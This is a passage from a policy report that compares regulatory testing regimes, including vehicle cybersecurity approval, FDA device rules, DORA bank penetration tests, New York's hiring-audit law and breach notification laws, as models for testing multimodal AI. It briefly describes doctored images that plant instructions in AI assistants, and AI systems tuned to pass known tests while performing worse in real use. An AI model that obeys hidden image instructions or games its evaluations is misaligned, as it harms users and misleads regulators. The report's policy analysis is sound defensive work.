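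The difficulty rating looks easier to transfer. A rule could require an assistant with access to payments to withstand any attack that a proficient person can develop in 25 days from public information. Regulators would have to revise the scale often, because better automated attack software can reduce a month of expert work to an afternoon.

### Cars and medical devices

UN Regulation 155 has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for up to three years, and then approval for each vehicle type. It must assess risks, test its protections, monitor attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority or its technical service also tests a vehicle.

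The regulation does not expressly require tests with altered images. The threats listed in its annex include false satellite navigation messages and interference with sensors, but not stickers on road signs. The manufacturer's risk assessment must go beyond the list where necessary, so an authority could ask about stickers. Whether it does depends on how it interprets this general duty, as is also the case under Article 15 of the AI Act.

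US law has imposed similar duties on makers of internet-capable medical devices since March 2023. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires them to plan for vulnerabilities, supply patches and list their software components. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse an application that lacks this information. Its guidance recommends penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, and tests with malformed inputs. A January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices also lists poisoned training data and inputs altered to deceive a model as threats. The statute does not require manufacturers to test with altered scans, but FDA reviewers can ask how a manufacturer dealt with that threat before they clear its device.

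Both regimes make market access depend on security work, which gives companies a strong reason to do it. There seems to be no published estimate of how many attacks either has prevented.

### Attacks on banks with the regulator's approval

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial companies since January 2025. Authorities select the larger and more important ones to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. An outside provider first studies who is likely to attack the company and how. Testers then use those attackers' methods on the company's live systems for at least 12 weeks, while nearly all its staff don't know about the test. Afterwards, the testers and the company's defenders review the test together, and the company plans its repairs.

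The authority attests that the company carried out the test properly, but there is no pass mark. The company has to fix what the testers found. DORA also requires testers to have suitable experience and insurance, and the largest banks have to use external testers.

This is probably the best existing model for the adaptive campaigns a multimodal product needs. If a selected insurer used an image-reading assistant for a critical function, testers could send the assistant doctored photographs, although the rules do not require this test.

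The effect of the tests is much harder to establish, because the results are confidential, for good reason, and companies that undergo such tests also spend more on security in other ways. The Bank of England publishes anonymised lessons from a similar British programme, CBEST, and some weaknesses, such as poor access controls and slow patching, recur from year to year. These recurring findings show that the testers are finding real problems, but also suggest that the lessons spread slowly to companies not yet tested.

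### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144 prohibits employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so at most about 5% of the employers had visibly complied.

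The other 95% may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs do. Employers with no such tool publish nothing, and neither do those that ignore the law, so an outsider can't tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Enforcement did little to resolve the doubt. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Few candidates would know that software had rejected them, let alone that the software had not been audited.

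The law covers bias, not security, so an audit of software that scores video interviews would compare results by sex and ethnicity but would not test how the software handles altered video. The law also lets companies decide privately whether it covers them, which would be an equal weakness in a rule on security audits. A rule that leaves this decision to companies should at least make them record it, so that a regulator can check it.

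### Did breach notification reduce identity theft?

US states adopted breach notification laws at different times from 2003 onwards, which let researchers compare states with and without one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. After controlling for fixed differences between states and for national trends, it estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

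The true effect could be larger, because a company that has to notify customers in California will often notify those in other states too, which makes states without a law look more like states with one. But many victims never report identity theft, and a notification law could change how many do.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) estimated the effects of different types of notification law by comparing each state that adopted one with a weighted mix of other states, a method called synthetic control. Basic duties to notify consumers had small effects. Laws that also required companies to notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, while laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches increased them by 4%.

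The second finding is surprising, and one study is not enough to settle it. A plausible explanation is that people who receive many unimportant warnings stop reading them. For AI, the study gives some support to sending reports to an authority that can act on them, and to setting a threshold that keeps out trivial alerts. It provides little evidence about deadlines, because it mainly compared what the laws required and whom companies had to tell.

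### Which features went with results?

| Rule | Is the threat defined? | Who tests? | What happens after a failure? | Are results public? | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition tests | Yes, by kind of attack | Accredited laboratories or government | No pass, and often no sale | Scores in the US government test; often only a pass elsewhere | Finds large differences between products |
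| UN Regulation 155 | Partly | Manufacturer and authority | No approval | No | Some models left the market |
| FDA rules | Partly | Manufacturer, sometimes with outsiders | FDA can refuse the device | Limited | No clear estimate |
| DORA bank tests | Yes, for each company | Experienced specialists | Required repairs | No | Finds real weaknesses; effect on attacks unknown |
| New York City audits | Yes, but for bias | Independent auditors | Small fines, rarely used | Yes, in principle | 18 of 391 employers posted audits |
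| Breach notification | Yes: data exposure | Nobody | Penalties vary by state | Often | About 6% less identity theft from breaches |

Six regimes are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, but comparing New York's rules with vehicle approval suggests that a check before sale secures compliance better than a fine that depends on complaints. New York had independent auditors and a duty to publish, but compliance was very low because employers risked almost nothing by not publishing. Vehicle makers have to comply because they cannot sell a car without approval.

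The quality of a test seems to depend most on a clearly defined threat. Face recognition laboratories know what they have to build and when they have succeeded. In the bank tests, the threat is defined separately for each company, with a similar result. This approach looks more suitable for AI products with many uses.

The evidence from face recognition strongly supports publishing scores, because a list of the systems that passed would have hidden most of the differences that the government test revealed.

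### Cost, box-ticking and delay

Testing costs are a serious problem for small companies. At an assumed €1,200 a day, the 25 person-days in the ISO/IEC draft would cost €30,000. A large bank could easily afford that, but a five-person company that released six major versions a year would pay €180,000 if each needed a full test. Established companies sometimes find compliance too expensive as well. In 2024, Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU because it did not meet the vehicle cybersecurity rules.

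DORA deals with this by selecting for these tests the companies whose failure would do the most damage and exempting the smallest. Size is a poorer guide for AI, because a tiny company can connect a model to thousands of customers' inboxes. A better criterion would be what the product can access and do. Sharing tests would also help. For example, the model's developer could pay for tests of the model, and each supplier could test only its own tools and permissions.

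New York's experience only partly supports the objection that audits become box-ticking, since most employers did not even produce the documents. Bank tests are harder to turn into a formality because testers have to try to break in while the defenders are unprepared.

When a test is predictable, companies may tune their products to pass it. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Without any deceit, an AI developer could also build a system that performs better in tests than in the real world by training it on the attacks that testers are known to use.

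Biometric testers have some defences against this. iBeta does not let clients choose the attacks, and it adapts them to each product. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, it has since added a harder level with custom-made realistic masks. The ISO/IEC draft requires testers at its upper two levels to include attacks that the product's threat description does not list. A law on multimodal testing could adopt this rule almost unchanged.

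Testing also delays releases. iBeta's testing takes four to eight weeks per level, and FIDO certification takes two to three months. That is tolerable for a fingerprint reader that will stay on sale for years, but some AI products change every few weeks. Delaying a release can also reduce security if the new version fixes a weakness, so a sensible rule would let urgent fixes go out first and require the full test afterwards.

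Security work can also have side effects after release. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) compared American hospitals before and after data breaches. In the three years after a breach, patients with chest pain waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for a heart test, and deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. They suspect that new security measures slowed staff down. Other effects of the breach could also explain the results, but the findings are a good reason to measure how a defence affects ordinary work, especially in a hospital that relies on software to read scans.

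### Where the comparison with multimodal AI fails

Someone using a mask to fool a bank's selfie check has to stand in front of the camera every time, whereas a doctored picture can be copied with almost no effort. If the picture works 1% of the time and an attacker sends it to 100,000 AI assistants, about 1,000 will follow the instructions in it. An error rate that is acceptable for a selfie check could therefore be far too high for an email assistant.

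Responsibility is also more divided for AI systems than for cars. A car maker chooses its cameras and software, is responsible for the whole vehicle and can recall it. The furniture shop's supplier only rents its model from another company, which is best able to fix the model. Copying the vehicle rules would put the duty on the supplier and leave that company out.

The breach notification studies were possible because victims of identity theft notice missing money and report it to a national database. Attacks through pictures or sound are harder to notice, and without a count of them, researchers cannot estimate whether a new duty reduced them. The AI Act's high-risk duties start eight months apart for listed uses and regulated products. This gap could give researchers a short comparison like the one the American states provided, but only if authorities begin collecting data on these attacks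 before December 2027.
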